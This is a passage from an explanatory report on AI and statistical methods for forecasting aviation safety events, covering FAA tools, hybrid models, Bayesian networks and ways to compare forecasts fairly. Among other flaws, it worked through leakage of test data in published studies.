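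The conflicts described in the fact sheet are mainly clashes between plans that lead to delays, although the word can also mean two aircraft on course to come too close. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), gives the system's aims as fewer delays, better traffic flow and more capacity. In *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026), a participant in the FAA's AI project said it was not focused on "safety critical functions". Better planning could still improve safety indirectly by easing controllers' workload.

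Neither FAA document gives an accuracy figure, such as the error in predicted traffic or the share of predicted conflicts that occurred. The FAA began using SMART around Washington in September 2026. In a letter of 9 October, lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The FAA extended the system nationwide on 10 November. Two weeks later, two dozen House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive information proving that the FAA had validated it, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They asked for answers by 30 November, and the FAA said it would respond to them directly.

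The other system, built with the software company Palantir, is closer to accident prevention. Politico's *Aviation officials turn to AI for combating runway issues* (2026) describes it as a tool to predict problems with take-offs and landings. In practice, it looks for places where problems recur. The FAA could then respond with new guidance, investment or upgrades, according to Werner's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* (2026).

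The tool does not predict single events. In March 2026 an airliner hit a fire truck on a runway at New York's LaGuardia Airport, killing both pilots. Newswav's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls*, citing Politico, reports that the tool could not have prevented the collision because it was designed to find recurring patterns rather than one event with several causes.

The work extends a review that the FAA began after the Washington collision. The FAA said in its *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025) that it was using machine learning and language models to search incident reports for risks at airports where helicopter routes run close to aeroplane traffic.

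It is unclear whether the FAA has measured how well the Palantir AI tool predicts which airports will have serious incidents. The agency could record the airports the tool flags at the start of a year, then count the serious incidents at each over the following months. It should compare the tool's list with a list of the airports that had the most incidents the previous year, adjusted for traffic and chance. If both lists contained the same airports, the FAA would have little reason to prefer the tool's warnings.

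## Hybrid and combined forecasts

Hybrid methods combine two or more models so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another. For example, exponential smoothing lags behind a trend, the grey model GM(1,1) extends a trend indefinitely, and LSTM networks need more data than accident records usually supply. Aviation researchers have averaged forecasts, corrected one model's errors with a second model, split a series into parts before forecasting it, and merged the outputs of classifiers. Bayesian networks can also combine accident records with expert judgement.

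Nearly all the studies report that the hybrid model performed best. The abstracts of four of the main studies rank the models without giving the size of the errors, so the value of the claimed gains depends largely on how the researchers ran the tests.

### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose two unbiased methods forecast a country's monthly incidents, and each has errors with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, one method will often be too high when the other is too low, so averaging the forecasts partly cancels the errors. The variance of the average's error is (100 + 100) ÷ 4 = 50, so its standard deviation is 7.1, 29% lower than either method's.

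Errors are rarely independent, because the methods learn from the same past data. If the two errors have correlation ρ and the same standard deviation σ, then

standard deviation of the average's error = σ √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2).

With σ = 10, this is 8.7 at a correlation of 0.5 and 9.7 at a correlation of 0.9.

Forecasts of rare accidents have strongly correlated errors even if the methods have nothing in common, because no method can predict the random variation in the count. In a country that averages 10 accidents a year, this variation adds 10 to the expected squared error of any forecast. If two methods each estimate the underlying rate with an independent error of about 2 accidents, each forecast has an expected squared error of 10 + 4 = 14, and the average of the two has 10 + 2 = 12. Averaging halves the avoidable part of the squared error, but the RMSE falls only from 3.7 to 3.5.

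A plain average can also be less accurate than the better method alone. If two methods have independent errors with standard deviations of 10 and 20, the error of their equal-weight average has a standard deviation of 11.2. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce this to 8.9, but choosing them requires knowing roughly how accurate each method is, which is hard to estimate well from a short series.

The five forecasts of ICAO's 2025 accident total worked out earlier were 64, 78, 94, 95 and 113. Their plain average is 89, only 4 above the actual count of 85, while the best single forecast was off by 7. The average did well because some forecasts were too low and others too high. If all five had been too low, the average could not have beaten the best of them.

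In *Prediction and Optimization Performance Models for Poor Information Sample Prediction Problems*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2021) compared a weighted average of five models (exponential, grey, polynomial, logistic and linear) with each model alone. They used 25 forecasting tasks, including Chinese counts of unsafe aviation events, flights, passenger traffic and mail. The weighted average came first in 9 tasks, second in 6 and third in 10. Its mean rank was 2.0, ahead of the polynomial model's 2.4.

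The polynomial model also came first 9 times, but it twice came fifth or last. Averaging therefore mainly protected against large errors. Some of that protection is arithmetic, because an average lies between the forecasts it combines and can never have the largest error. Ranks also do not show how much accuracy a forecaster gains or loses by choosing the average.

### IOWA and weights that depend on the outcome

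*Forecasting Civil Aviation Incident Rate in China Using a Combined Prediction Model* (Sun and Geng, 2021) combines three models with a more elaborate kind of average, the induced ordered weighted averaging (IOWA) operator. The models are a non-linear regression, a grey Verhulst model and Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, fitted to China's 12 annual rates of incidents per 10,000 flight hours from 2008 to 2019.

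An ordinary weighted average gives each model a fixed weight. IOWA attaches the weights to places in a ranking, and the ranking changes from year to year:

1. Calculate how accurate each model was in a given year, usually as 1 − abs(error) ÷ actual value.
2. Sort that year's forecasts from the most accurate to the least accurate.
3. Multiply the most accurate forecast by w₁, the next by w₂ and the last by w₃, and add the results.
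4. Choose the weights, which must add up to 1, that give the smallest sum of squared errors over all years.

The problem is that the first step, ranking the forecasts by accuracy, requires the actual value. Suppose two models forecast 80 and 110 incidents, and the more accurate forecast gets a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. If the actual count is 100, the forecast of 110 ranks first, and the combination is 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 80 = 104. If the actual count is 85, the forecast of 80 ranks first, and the combination is 86. The combined "forecast" moves towards the actual count even though the two models' forecasts are the same in both cases.

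This gives IOWA a large advantage on past data that disappears in real use. If two unbiased models have independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance, neither is better in the long run, yet the IOWA weights that fit past data best are about 0.82 and 0.18. In the table, the expected squared error of a single model is set to 1.

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Either model alone | 1.00 |
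| Plain average | 0.50 |
| IOWA on past years, with the ranking known | 0.30 |
| IOWA on a future year, with the ranking guessed | 0.70 |

IOWA appears much more accurate than the plain average on past years, but it is less accurate on future years because it then puts most of the weight on a model picked at random.

Forecasters can instead rank the models by their average accuracy over recent years. Each model then has a fixed weight for the coming year, so the method becomes an ordinary weighted average. It may still forecast well, but its accuracy has to be measured using this ranking.

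Sun and Geng report that the combination was more accurate than any of the three models, but their abstract mentions no hold-out years. If they tested it on the same years they used to set the weights, the combination had to do at least as well as any single model that held the same rank every year, and ranking the models in hindsight would have helped it further. They also had to estimate the parameters of three models and two free weights from twelve rates.

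The study forecast rates of 0.524 for 2020 and 0.551 for 2021, which it describes as a significant increase on 2019. Comparing these forecasts with the recorded rates would be a fairer test than the fit to earlier years, although the pandemic would make the test unusually hard.

### Correcting errors with a Markov chain

A second model can also forecast the first model's errors. Grey-Markov forecasts do this by sorting past errors into a few states and estimating how often one state follows another:

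1. Fit a grey model to the past counts or rates.
2. Divide each actual value by the fitted value. A ratio of 1.2 means the model was too low and the actual value was 20% higher.
3. Sort the ratios into states, such as "too high", "about right" and "too low".
4. For each state, calculate the share of cases in which each other state came next. These shares form the transition matrix.
5. Find the most likely state for the coming year and multiply the grey forecast by the midpoint of that state's range.

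Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) fitted a grey-Markov model to China's incident rate per 10,000 flight hours from 2005 to 2020 and forecast the rate for 2021. The Markov-corrected forecast was more accurate than that of the plain grey model, the only model they compared it with.

A single test year is weak evidence of which model is better. A correction that was equally likely to help or harm would still beat GM(1,1) half the time. It would have to win in five test years out of five for luck to be an unlikely explanation, since the probability of that happening by chance is about 3%. GM(1,1) is also a weak baseline, because its forecast was far from ICAO's 2025 total. A forecast that repeated the 2020 rate would have been a more useful comparison.

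Sixteen annual rates give only 15 year-to-year changes. A four-state matrix has 12 probabilities to estimate, because each row of four must add up to 1. Many of the estimates therefore depend on one or two cases.

#### A three-year test that used the answers

*Study on Civil Aviation Unsafe Incident Prediction Based on Markov Optimization*, by Lu, Li and colleagues, describes a similar method in enough detail to retrace every step. They fitted a grey model and simple exponential smoothing to China's yearly counts of unsafe events from 2000 to 2012, and combined them with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. They sorted the errors into four states and used a Markov chain to correct the forecasts for 2013 to 2015. The reported accuracy was 98.0%, 98.5% and 91.9%, compared with 75–81% without the correction.

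The combined model's estimates were far too low in each of the last four fitted years, so all four years were in the fourth state, "extremely underestimated". The transition matrix therefore gives a probability of 1 that the chain will stay in this state, but this is based on only three transitions, which are compatible with a true probability as low as 37%. Because the chain can never leave the fourth state, the Markov correction simply multiplies every later forecast by 1.22, the midpoint of the state's range.

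The larger problem is that half of each year's actual count went into its own smoothing forecast. A smoothed value for 2013 is half the 2013 count plus half the previous smoothed value, so it can serve only as a forecast for 2014. But the published figures match the study's formulas to two decimal places only if each year's smoothed value is used as the forecast for that same year.

The next table compares the published results with forecasts that use only earlier counts. The recorded totals come from the later study by Lu, Sun and colleagues.

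| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded events | 302 | 324 | 394 | |
| Published, with Markov correction | 296 | 319 | 362 | 14 |
| Same weights and correction, earlier counts only | 274 | 299 | 322 | 42 |
| Repeat last year's count | 295 | 302 | 324 | 33 |

Without the leaked counts, the hybrid is less accurate than repeating last year's total. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the hybrid, because the leak also made its past errors look smaller, which left the correction too weak. Re-estimating the correction from forecasts for 2009 to 2012 made without the leaked counts gives a factor of about 1.44 instead of 1.22. The average miss is then 21, better than repeating last year's total but worse than the published result.

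Any benefit from multiplying the two models' forecasts by 1.22 comes from the trend. The number of events was rising quickly and both models lagged behind it, so the correction was bound to help while the rise continued. Exponential smoothing with a trend term addresses the same lag directly and, unlike the fixed correction, adapts when growth slows.

#### Twenty-four forecasts for one year

Lu, Sun and colleagues tested the Markov correction more widely and found that it made the forecast less accurate in 28 of 78 trials. They prefer a simpler method they call error elimination, which scales a forecast up or down by the model's average past percentage error and repeats this until the average is acceptably small. It beat the Markov correction in 43 of the 78 trials, but if the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than 40% of the time. Error elimination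 also made the forecast less accurate in 36 trials, compared with 28 for the Markov correction.

Their final example forecasts China's unsafe events in 2017 from the counts for 2000 to 2016. The five models and their weighted average each give one uncorrected forecast and three corrected ones, using either of two corrections or both, for a total of 24 forecasts of one number. The actual count was 597. The 18 corrected forecasts ranged from 470 to 746, and the closest, the weighted average with a Markov correction, missed by 3.

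Such a small miss is weak evidence about the method. Even a forecaster who knew the true rate would usually have missed by more, because a Poisson count of this size has a standard deviation of 24. If 18 forecasts had independent errors with the same overall spread as these, the closest would miss by about 5 on average. A forecast that repeated the 2016 count of 541 would have missed by 56, and only 8 of the 18 corrected forecasts did better.

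The result gives some support for averaging. The three corrected versions of the weighted average were the three closest of the 18, and earlier trials had given the researchers reason to favour the average. But the three versions share one underlying forecast, so their success is closer to one result than to three, whether it came from luck or skill.

### Splitting a series before forecasting it

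Decomposition separates a series into simpler parts, such as a trend and a seasonal pattern, before a second model makes the forecast. Su, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Aviation risk prediction based on Prophet–LSTM hybrid algorithm*, applied this idea to Chinese civil aviation incidents from 2002 to 2021. The first model is Prophet, a forecasting program that Facebook released in 2017. It describes a series as

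y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + error,

where g is a trend made of straight or curved pieces, s is a repeating seasonal pattern and h is the effect of holidays or other special dates. The seasonal pattern is a sum of sine and cosine waves.

In the hybrid, Prophet splits the incident series into its components, and the LSTM uses them as inputs to produce the forecast. In principle, Prophet models the regular patterns, so the LSTM needs less data to learn how each period depends on earlier ones. Su and colleagues report that the hybrid was more accurate and more stable than Prophet alone, an LSTM alone and two other models.

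Whether that result reflects forecasting skill depends on which data Prophet decomposed. If it decomposed the whole series, including the test period, the trend and seasonal values for that period already contain information about the counts to be forecast. It is unclear from the abstract whether the decomposition stopped at the start of the test period.

ICAO's accident totals show how much this can matter. A straight line fitted to the five counts from 2020 to 2024 predicts 97.8 accidents in 2025, which is 12.8 above the actual count. A line fitted to all six counts, including 2025, gives 91.1 for that year, which is 6.1 too high. An LSTM given the second line as an input would start with about half the error. Prophet's trend can bend, so it could follow the test data more closely than a straight line does.

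To avoid the leak, researchers have to run Prophet only on data up to the forecast date, extend its components into the future, and repeat this for each new date. This makes the task much harder. In this series, a test on the final years would include the pandemic, which a trend fitted up to the end of 2019 would not predict.

The same precaution applies when researchers use one method to choose the inputs for another. Before training their LSTM, Zeng and colleagues selected possible causes of accidents with LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero. For a fair forecast of 2020, this selection must use only data from before 2020.

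Some hybrids use curve fitting to create more training data for a neural network. Ni, Wang and Che (2019), in *Risk Index Prediction of Civil Aviation Based on Deep Neural Network*, started with 48 months of Chinese data on unsafe events in six categories, such as flight crew and weather. They added 132 rows of moving averages and 1,620 points from fitted curves, which brought the training set to 1,800 rows but added no information beyond the original 48 months.

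The target was a monthly risk index, and the test covered January to May 2016. The deep network had an average error of 2.0 index points, compared with 4.4 for an ordinary neural network. Only the deep network beat the simple baseline of reusing the index from the same month of 2015, which had an average error of 3.8. However, the network appears to have received the events of each test month as inputs. If so, it estimated each month's index from that month's own events, which is useful for filling in an index but is not forecasting.

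### Joining classifiers

Two classifiers can complement each other when they use different information about an event. In *Ensemble machine learning models for aviation incident risk prediction*, Zhang and Mahadevan (2019) combined a support vector machine with a group of neural networks to grade reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The reports span 11 years, according to *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Analytic Methods for Aviation Accident Research* (2025).

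The method has these steps:

1. Sort past events into five risk groups, from low to high, according to their consequences.
2. Train a support vector machine to predict the group from the written synopsis.
3. Train several neural networks to predict it from coded details of the circumstances.
4. Merge the two sets of predictions with a fusion rule based on probabilities.
5. Use a probabilistic decision tree to turn the risk group into probabilities for specific outcomes.

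The choice of fusion rule can change the answer considerably. Suppose 20% of reports belong to the high-risk group. For one report, the text model gives a probability of 70% and the model using coded details gives 40%. A plain average is 55%. But both figures are above the usual 20%, so if the two models provided independent evidence, they would reinforce each other. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds and divides by the starting odds:

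(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) ÷ (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 6.2,

which corresponds to a probability of 86%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because the synopsis and the coded details describe the same event and overlap. Treating them as independent would count the shared evidence twice and make the hybrid overconfident.

Zhang and Mahadevan compared the hybrid with three individual models using ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the reports into ten parts, trained the models on nine, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. The hybrid did best, and statistical tests supported the result. This is better evidence than a single test year because every report contributes to the score. The statistical tests can still overstate the certainty of the result, because any two training sets share eight-ninths of their reports.

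The hybrid's gain may also come partly from having more information, if the individual models used only the text or only the coded details. Comparing the hybrid with a single model given both would show how much the fusion rule itself contributes.

The hybrid model grades reports rather than forecasting events, and the synopsis may mention the consequence that determines the risk group. Random folds also mix years, so the test does not show how well the model would grade next year's reports. Because the grades depend on consequences, a report of two aircraft that missed each other by a few metres and landed normally could get a low grade. The model could still help analysts decide which reports to read first.

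More recent hybrids often use different types of layers in one network. In *Risk assessment of civil aviation cabin safety incidents*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 8,280 reports of abnormal events in aircraft cabins from 2004 to 2024. Their model combines convolutional layers, which pick out short phrases, with an LSTM and an attention mechanism. It reached an accuracy of 95.0% and an F1 of 94.2% on the test set, compared with 89.5% and 89.0% for XGBoost.

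A gap of 5.6 percentage points is too large to be due to chance if the test set contained even a tenth of the reports. But XGBoost and the network process text very differently, and that could explain the gap instead of the combination of layers. Removing one kind of layer at a time would separate the two explanations. Janakiraman did this with the network for fast approaches and found that one of the layers added little or nothing.

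The same review covers 87 papers on machine learning and aviation accidents, and still lists hybrid models among its directions for future research.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events with arrows from causes to effects. Each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. The probability of any complete chain of events is the product of the relevant entries:

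P(all events) = product of P(each event, given its direct causes).

Analysts can take some probabilities from records and ask experts for the rest, so a network can include situations that have rarely occurred.

For example, suppose a runway is wet for 10% of landings, 5% of aircraft touch down late, and the two are independent. The following invented figures give the number of overruns per million landings in each situation:

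| | Normal touchdown | Late touchdown |
|---|---|---|
| Dry runway | 0.1 | 2 |
| Wet runway | 1 | 50 |

On a wet runway, the risk of an overrun is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 per million. Over all landings it is 0.52 per million. The network can also work backwards from an overrun to its likely causes:

P(wet runway, given an overrun) = 0.10 × 3.45 ÷ 0.52 = 66%.

Airports could measure how often runways are wet, and flight data would show how often aircraft touch down late. The figure of 50 would most likely come from an expert, because only one landing in 200 combines both conditions. Those landings account for nearly half of all overruns in the example. If the true figure were 100, the overall risk would be 0.77 per million instead of 0.52.

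Expert opinion and records can also be combined in the same entry. If an expert puts a probability at 20% and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of ten cases, the opinion counts as 2 events in 10 cases. Adding a record of 3 events in 5 cases gives (2 + 3) ÷ (10 + 5) = 33%. The Poisson-gamma model updates in the same way, and the expert's influence fades as cases accumulate. *A Bayesian-entropy Network for Information Fusion and Reliability Assessment*, which deals with air traffic control, instead adds outside information by multiplying the usual result of Bayes' rule by an exponential term that makes the answer satisfy extra constraints.

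#### Networks built from accident files

Researchers at Vanderbilt University built a Bayesian network from the sequences of events that NTSB investigators record for each accident. According to the university's *Aviation Safety* page, the network can diagnose the cause of an accident or predict the risk of one.

The accident records available for building such a network are sparse. *Hierarchical Multilabel Classification for Fine-Level Event Extraction from Aviation Accident Reports* counts 1,432 detailed codes in the NTSB's system, of which 602 appear in fewer than ten reports. There will often be no cases from which to estimate a probability that depends on two or three of these codes at once. The paper also cites Rao and Marais's finding that more than 82% of general aviation accidents had event chains averaging two steps or fewer, which leaves little information about how one event leads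 to another.

Accident files also contain no uneventful flights, so estimating the risk that follows an event takes other data. Vanderbilt states that hard landings occur on 1% of flights and account for 35% of accidents. Combining these figures with ICAO's 2025 rate of 2.24 accidents per million flights gives

P(accident, given a hard landing) = 0.35 × 2.24 ÷ 0.01 = 78 per million,

or about one in 13,000. The accident file supplies only the 35%. The other two numbers require data on ordinary flights, and the result is rough because the three figures come from different sources. Some of these hard landings were also the accident itself, since the impact broke the aircraft, so the figure overstates how useful a hard landing is as an advance warning.

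#### Checking the forecasts

In a 2011 paper that Ni and colleagues cite, Brooker asked whether Bayesian networks can predict aviation risk accurately. One reason for doubt is that experts may know little beyond the few accidents already in the records. Another is that a network is assumed to include every important shared cause, but may omit some.

Suppose two safeguards each fail on one flight in 1,000. A network that treats the failures as independent forecasts one double failure per million flights. But if half of each safeguard's failures happen on the 1% of flights where maintenance is poor, each safeguard fails on 5% of those flights, and double failures occur about 25 times per million flights overall. The network's forecast would be far too low even though each safeguard's failure rate was correct.

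The Vanderbilt page does not describe any comparison of the network's predicted risks with later accidents, although other groups may have published such checks for their own networks. These checks require a very large number of flights. In the runway example, distinguishing an overrun risk of 0.52 per million from one of 0.77 would take about 33 million landings, nearly a year of the world's scheduled flights. An airline or regulator could check the parts of the network that involve more common events much sooner. A few months of flight data would show whether aircraft touch down late on 5% of landings and whether late touchdowns are independent of wet runways.

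## Comparing forecasting methods fairly

A fair comparison keeps the outcome, horizon and cases the same for every method, and allows only information available on the forecast date. Researchers also need to test on data from after the training period, include a simple baseline, put equal effort into tuning each method, and report how uncertain the difference in scores is. Few of the aviation studies meet all these conditions.

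### The same cases and the same information

If one method drops records with missing fields, researchers should score the other methods only on the remaining records. They should also not choose test cases by their outcome. Suppose a country averages 10 accidents a year and an analyst tests forecasts only on years with 14 or more. Those years average about 15 accidents, so a forecaster who always predicts 15 will score better than one who predicts the true mean of 10.

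It is harder to give every method the same information, because agencies publish figures late and then revise them. IATA, for example, revised its figures after widening its definition of an accident. A test forecast for 2020 should use the figures as they stood at the end of 2019. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for reconstructing past data in this way, including revisions.

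The same paper describes a form of leakage that particularly affects language models. A 2026 model's training data may include ICAO's count of airline accidents in 2024. If a researcher asks the model to "forecast" that total, it may use the figure even if the question omits it. Hiding later documents from the model reduces the problem but may not eliminate it. Testing on events after the model's training data end is safer, as is recording forecasts before the outcome is known. For annual accident totals, this means waiting a year for each test result.

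When forecasting methods use different inputs, the more accurate one may have a better algorithm or just better data. For example, an LSTM that uses reported causes and past totals could beat an ARIMA model that uses only past totals, even if the LSTM would be no more accurate with the totals alone. Comparing the methods on the same inputs shows which algorithm is better. A second comparison, with the best inputs available to each method, is needed to show which complete system is better.

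### Testing with a rolling start date

A single test year gives one error per method. Rolling-origin evaluation gets more from the same series by moving the forecast date forward. The procedure in *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, works like this:

1. Choose a forecast date and fit each method to the data before it.
2. Forecast over the horizon that matters in practice, such as the next 12 months.
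3. Move the date forward, fit the methods again and make new forecasts.
4. Average each method's errors over all the forecast dates.

The data used for fitting can include all earlier years or only a fixed number of recent ones. *Greykite* recommends whichever is closer to how the forecaster will use the method. At each date, researchers also have to repeat every step that learns from the data, including the smoothing, decomposition and normalisation that *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* names as possible sources of leakage.

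ICAO's accident totals show how a rolling test can change a ranking. For 2025 alone, exponential smoothing with α = 0.5 was closer than repeating the previous year's count, with errors of 7 and 10. Over four forecast dates, it did worse:

| Year | Accidents | Squared error, repeat last year | Squared error, smoothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| 2023 | 66 | 4 | 100 | 96 |
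| 2024 | 95 | 841 | 1,156 | 315 |
| 2025 | 85 | 100 | 49 | −51 |
| Average | | 300 | 390 | 90 |

Most of the gap comes from 2024, when accidents rose sharply and smoothing lagged further behind. With only four forecasts, one such year can determine the result.

### Baselines and equal tuning

Researchers should compare a new method with several simple baselines, such as the most recent accident count, the average of recent years and exponential smoothing. They should choose these baselines before they see the test results, because otherwise they can pick the weakest ones.

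Beating even the simplest baseline can be difficult. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) forecast the S&P 500 share index one day ahead. Combined forecasts from two types of recurrent network had slightly larger errors than a baseline that repeated the last value, but the difference over 966 trading days was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the test was too small to show a difference either way, not that the networks were as good as the baseline. Aviation studies with five or ten test years have far less evidence.

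Tuning one method more than another can make it look better when it isn't. Suppose 20 versions of a network are equally good and their test scores differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 5%. The best of the 20 will look about 9% better than the average version. An ARIMA model run only once gets no such benefit.

The usual way to make the comparison fair is to divide the data into three periods. Researchers fit each method to the first, choose its settings on the second, and use the third only once, for the final score. Each method should get a similar number of trials or a similar amount of computing time. Researchers should also report how many versions they tried, since readers cannot otherwise judge how much of a method's advantage came from choosing the best of those versions.

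### The Diebold-Mariano test

The Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995, is the standard way to check whether a difference in forecast accuracy is larger than chance. For each test period t, let d(t) be the first method's loss minus the second's. The loss can be the squared error or another score, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the test for forecasts stated as probability distributions. The statistic is

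DM = average of d ÷ √(V ÷ n),

where n is the number of test forecasts. For forecasts one period ahead, V is the variance of d. Forecasts h periods ahead overlap, so their errors are correlated, and V becomes

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₍ₕ₋₁₎),

where γ₀ is the variance and γₖ is the covariance between values of d that are k periods apart. If DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level. According to *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024), this assumes that d behaves in the same way throughout the test, that values far apart are nearly independent, and that the average of d is close to normally distributed.

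The last assumption requires many forecasts. For short tests, researchers often use a correction that Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold published in 1997. As *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) sets out, it multiplies DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) ÷ n]

and compares the result with a Student's t distribution, which has a stricter threshold when n is small. For one-step forecasts, this is the same as an ordinary paired t-test on the losses.

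In the ICAO example, the differences are 0, 96, 315 and −51, so DM is 1.28 and the corrected value is 1.11. The threshold with four forecasts is 3.18, so the test gives no reason to prefer repeating the last count to smoothing. If two methods were equally accurate and d were normally distributed, using the uncorrected statistic and the 1.96 threshold with four forecasts would lead to wrongly finding a difference nearly one time in five, instead of one in twenty.

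Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the estimate of V is often negative for forecasts several steps ahead when samples are small. The statistic cannot then be calculated, because it uses the square root of that estimate. For two-step forecasts, this happens whenever the estimated correlation between neighbouring values of d is below −0.5. Other estimates of V are never negative, but the analyst must choose how many covariances to include and how much weight to give them. *ForeComp* (2026) warns that this choice can change the result of a short test, and provides software that shows the result for a range of choices.

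#### When nothing happens

The test can also strongly favour the worse forecaster when events are rare. Suppose an airport has a 2% chance of a serious incident each month. One forecaster states 2% and another states 1%. There is a 62% chance that 24 months will pass without an incident. If they do, the second forecaster has the better logarithmic score every month, by the same amount each time. The variance of d is then zero, so DM is infinite, in favour of the forecaster who stated half the true risk. If the stated risks varied slightly from month to month, DM would be finite but still very large.

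*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a similar result for interval forecasts. When few observations are likely to fall outside the intervals, the test almost always favours the narrower interval, whether or not it is better. No valid test has much power here, because the effective sample size is the number of observations that fall outside the intervals, not the number of periods.

#### Comparing models rather than forecasts

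*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) argues that researchers often misuse the Diebold-Mariano test. The test was meant to compare forecasts, such as those published by two agencies, but most researchers use it to compare models by holding back part of an old data set. To compare models, Diebold prefers methods that use the full sample, and he largely rejects the idea that held-out data protect against overfitting.

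Holding back years for testing leaves little data for fitting when an accident series is short. With 27 annual totals, a ten-year test leaves only 17. An information criterion such as AIC can compare models fitted to all 27, but its penalty for extra parameters is hard to calculate for a neural network whose designer tried many layouts, or for a hybrid whose weights depend on the actual outcomes. For these methods, a test on later data that nobody has used is still more convincing.

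A method can also lose the comparison and still be useful. *Forecasting* describes encompassing tests, which ask whether one forecast already contains all the useful information in another. A simple version fits

actual count − forecast 1 = λ × (forecast 2 − forecast 1) + error.

λ is the weight given to the second forecast in the best combination of the two. If λ is zero, the second forecast adds nothing. If λ is 0.3, the second forecast gets a weight of 30%, even if it is less accurate on its own. For a regulator deciding whether to add a second method to an existing one, testing whether λ is zero is more relevant than testing which method is better.

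### How 160 years of data can be too few

Suppose the true mean is 10 accidents a year and counts follow a Poisson distribution. One method forecasts 10 every year, and another forecasts 11. If y accidents happen, the second method's squared error exceeds the first's by

(y − 11)² − (y − 10)² = 21 − 2y.

The average of this difference is 21 − 20 = 1. Its standard deviation is twice that of y, or 2√10 = 6.3. After n years, the average difference has a standard error of 6.3 ÷ √n, so the expected difference of 1 equals two standard errors when

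n = (2 × 6.3)² = 160 years.

Even after 160 years, a test would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 310 years. In a five-year test, the worse method would have the lower squared error about 35% of the time.

If one method is exactly right and the other is wrong by a share r of a mean μ, then

years needed = 16 ÷ (r² × μ).

| Expected events a year | Second method off by 10% | Off by 20% | Off by 50% |
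|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 years | 400 years | 64 years |
| 10 | 160 years | 40 years | 6.4 years |
| 100 | 16 years | 4 years | 0.6 years |
| 1,000 | 1.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.06 years |

Multiplying the years by the events per year gives 16 ÷ r² events. For a 10% error (r = 0.1), that is 1,600 events, however long they take to accumulate.

Splitting the years into months doesn't help by itself. The monthly mean is 0.83, and the two forecasts are 0.83 and 0.92. The expected difference in squared error falls to 0.007 and its standard deviation to 0.15, so it still takes 160 years (1,920 months) for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. Monthly data help only if the methods differ in how they spread accidents across the months, for example because only one includes a seasonal pattern.

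Forecast errors can be detected sooner when events are more frequent. If yearly counts varied only by Poisson scatter, a 10% error in a forecast of 1,000 incidents a year would show up in under two years. But if the underlying risk also shifts unpredictably by about 10% from year to year, detecting the error would take nearly 18 years, and at least 16 however many incidents occurred each year. A method that predicts incidents well may also not be the better one for predicting accidents.

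**Pooling** data from several airports or countries provides more events over the same number of years. With 20 countries that each average 10 accidents, the time needed falls from 160 years to 8 if the countries' results are independent. Shared influences such as a pandemic make the results less independent. If the differences in loss have a correlation of 0.1 between countries, the time needed rises to about 23 years.

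**A better score** sometimes separates two methods sooner. In the one-country example, the logarithmic score takes about 165 years, slightly longer than squared error. The choice of score matters more when places differ in size. Suppose one airport has 100 incidents a year, 100 others have one each, and the second method's forecasts are 10% too high everywhere. Squared error takes about 16 years to separate the methods because it gives nearly all the weight to the large airport. The logarithmic score uses all the airports and takes about 8 years. It can also distinguish two methods that forecast the same mean but differ in their uncertainty, which squared error cannot.

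For national accident totals, a test over any realistic number of years will usually show "no significant difference" between two methods, even if one is moderately better. Reporting the average difference with an interval around it is more informative, because the interval shows how large an advantage is still consistent with the data.

### What the comparative reviews found

Three reviews of aviation research report no test of statistical, machine-learning and hybrid methods on common data, so they do not establish which kind works best.

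Monika, Verma and Kumar (2021), in *A Comparative Overview of Accident Forecasting Approaches for Aviation Safety*, discuss data mining, time-series methods, neural networks and ensembles, which combine several models. They conclude that combining methods that use different information has outstanding prospects for forecasting accidents. In the abstract, they support this by saying that each method has strengths and weaknesses, but they cite no measured gain. Their conclusion is plausible, but the overview is not independent evidence of how much accuracy a combination adds.

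*A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Analytic Methods for Aviation Accident Research* selected its 87 papers from 3,832 search results. Classification was the main task in 59% of them and regression, which predicts a number, in 1%. The only study its appendix lists under regression predicts landing measurements rather than accident totals, so the review contains almost nothing about forecasting accident counts.

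The review did not compare machine learning with traditional statistical techniques, which it describes as outside its scope. But it credits machine learning with finding risk factors that traditional methods could not. That passage gives logistic regression as an example of a traditional technique, while the review's totals count it as a machine-learning algorithm, so a study that used it could count for either side. The review also notes that very few of the studies tested their models in real operations.

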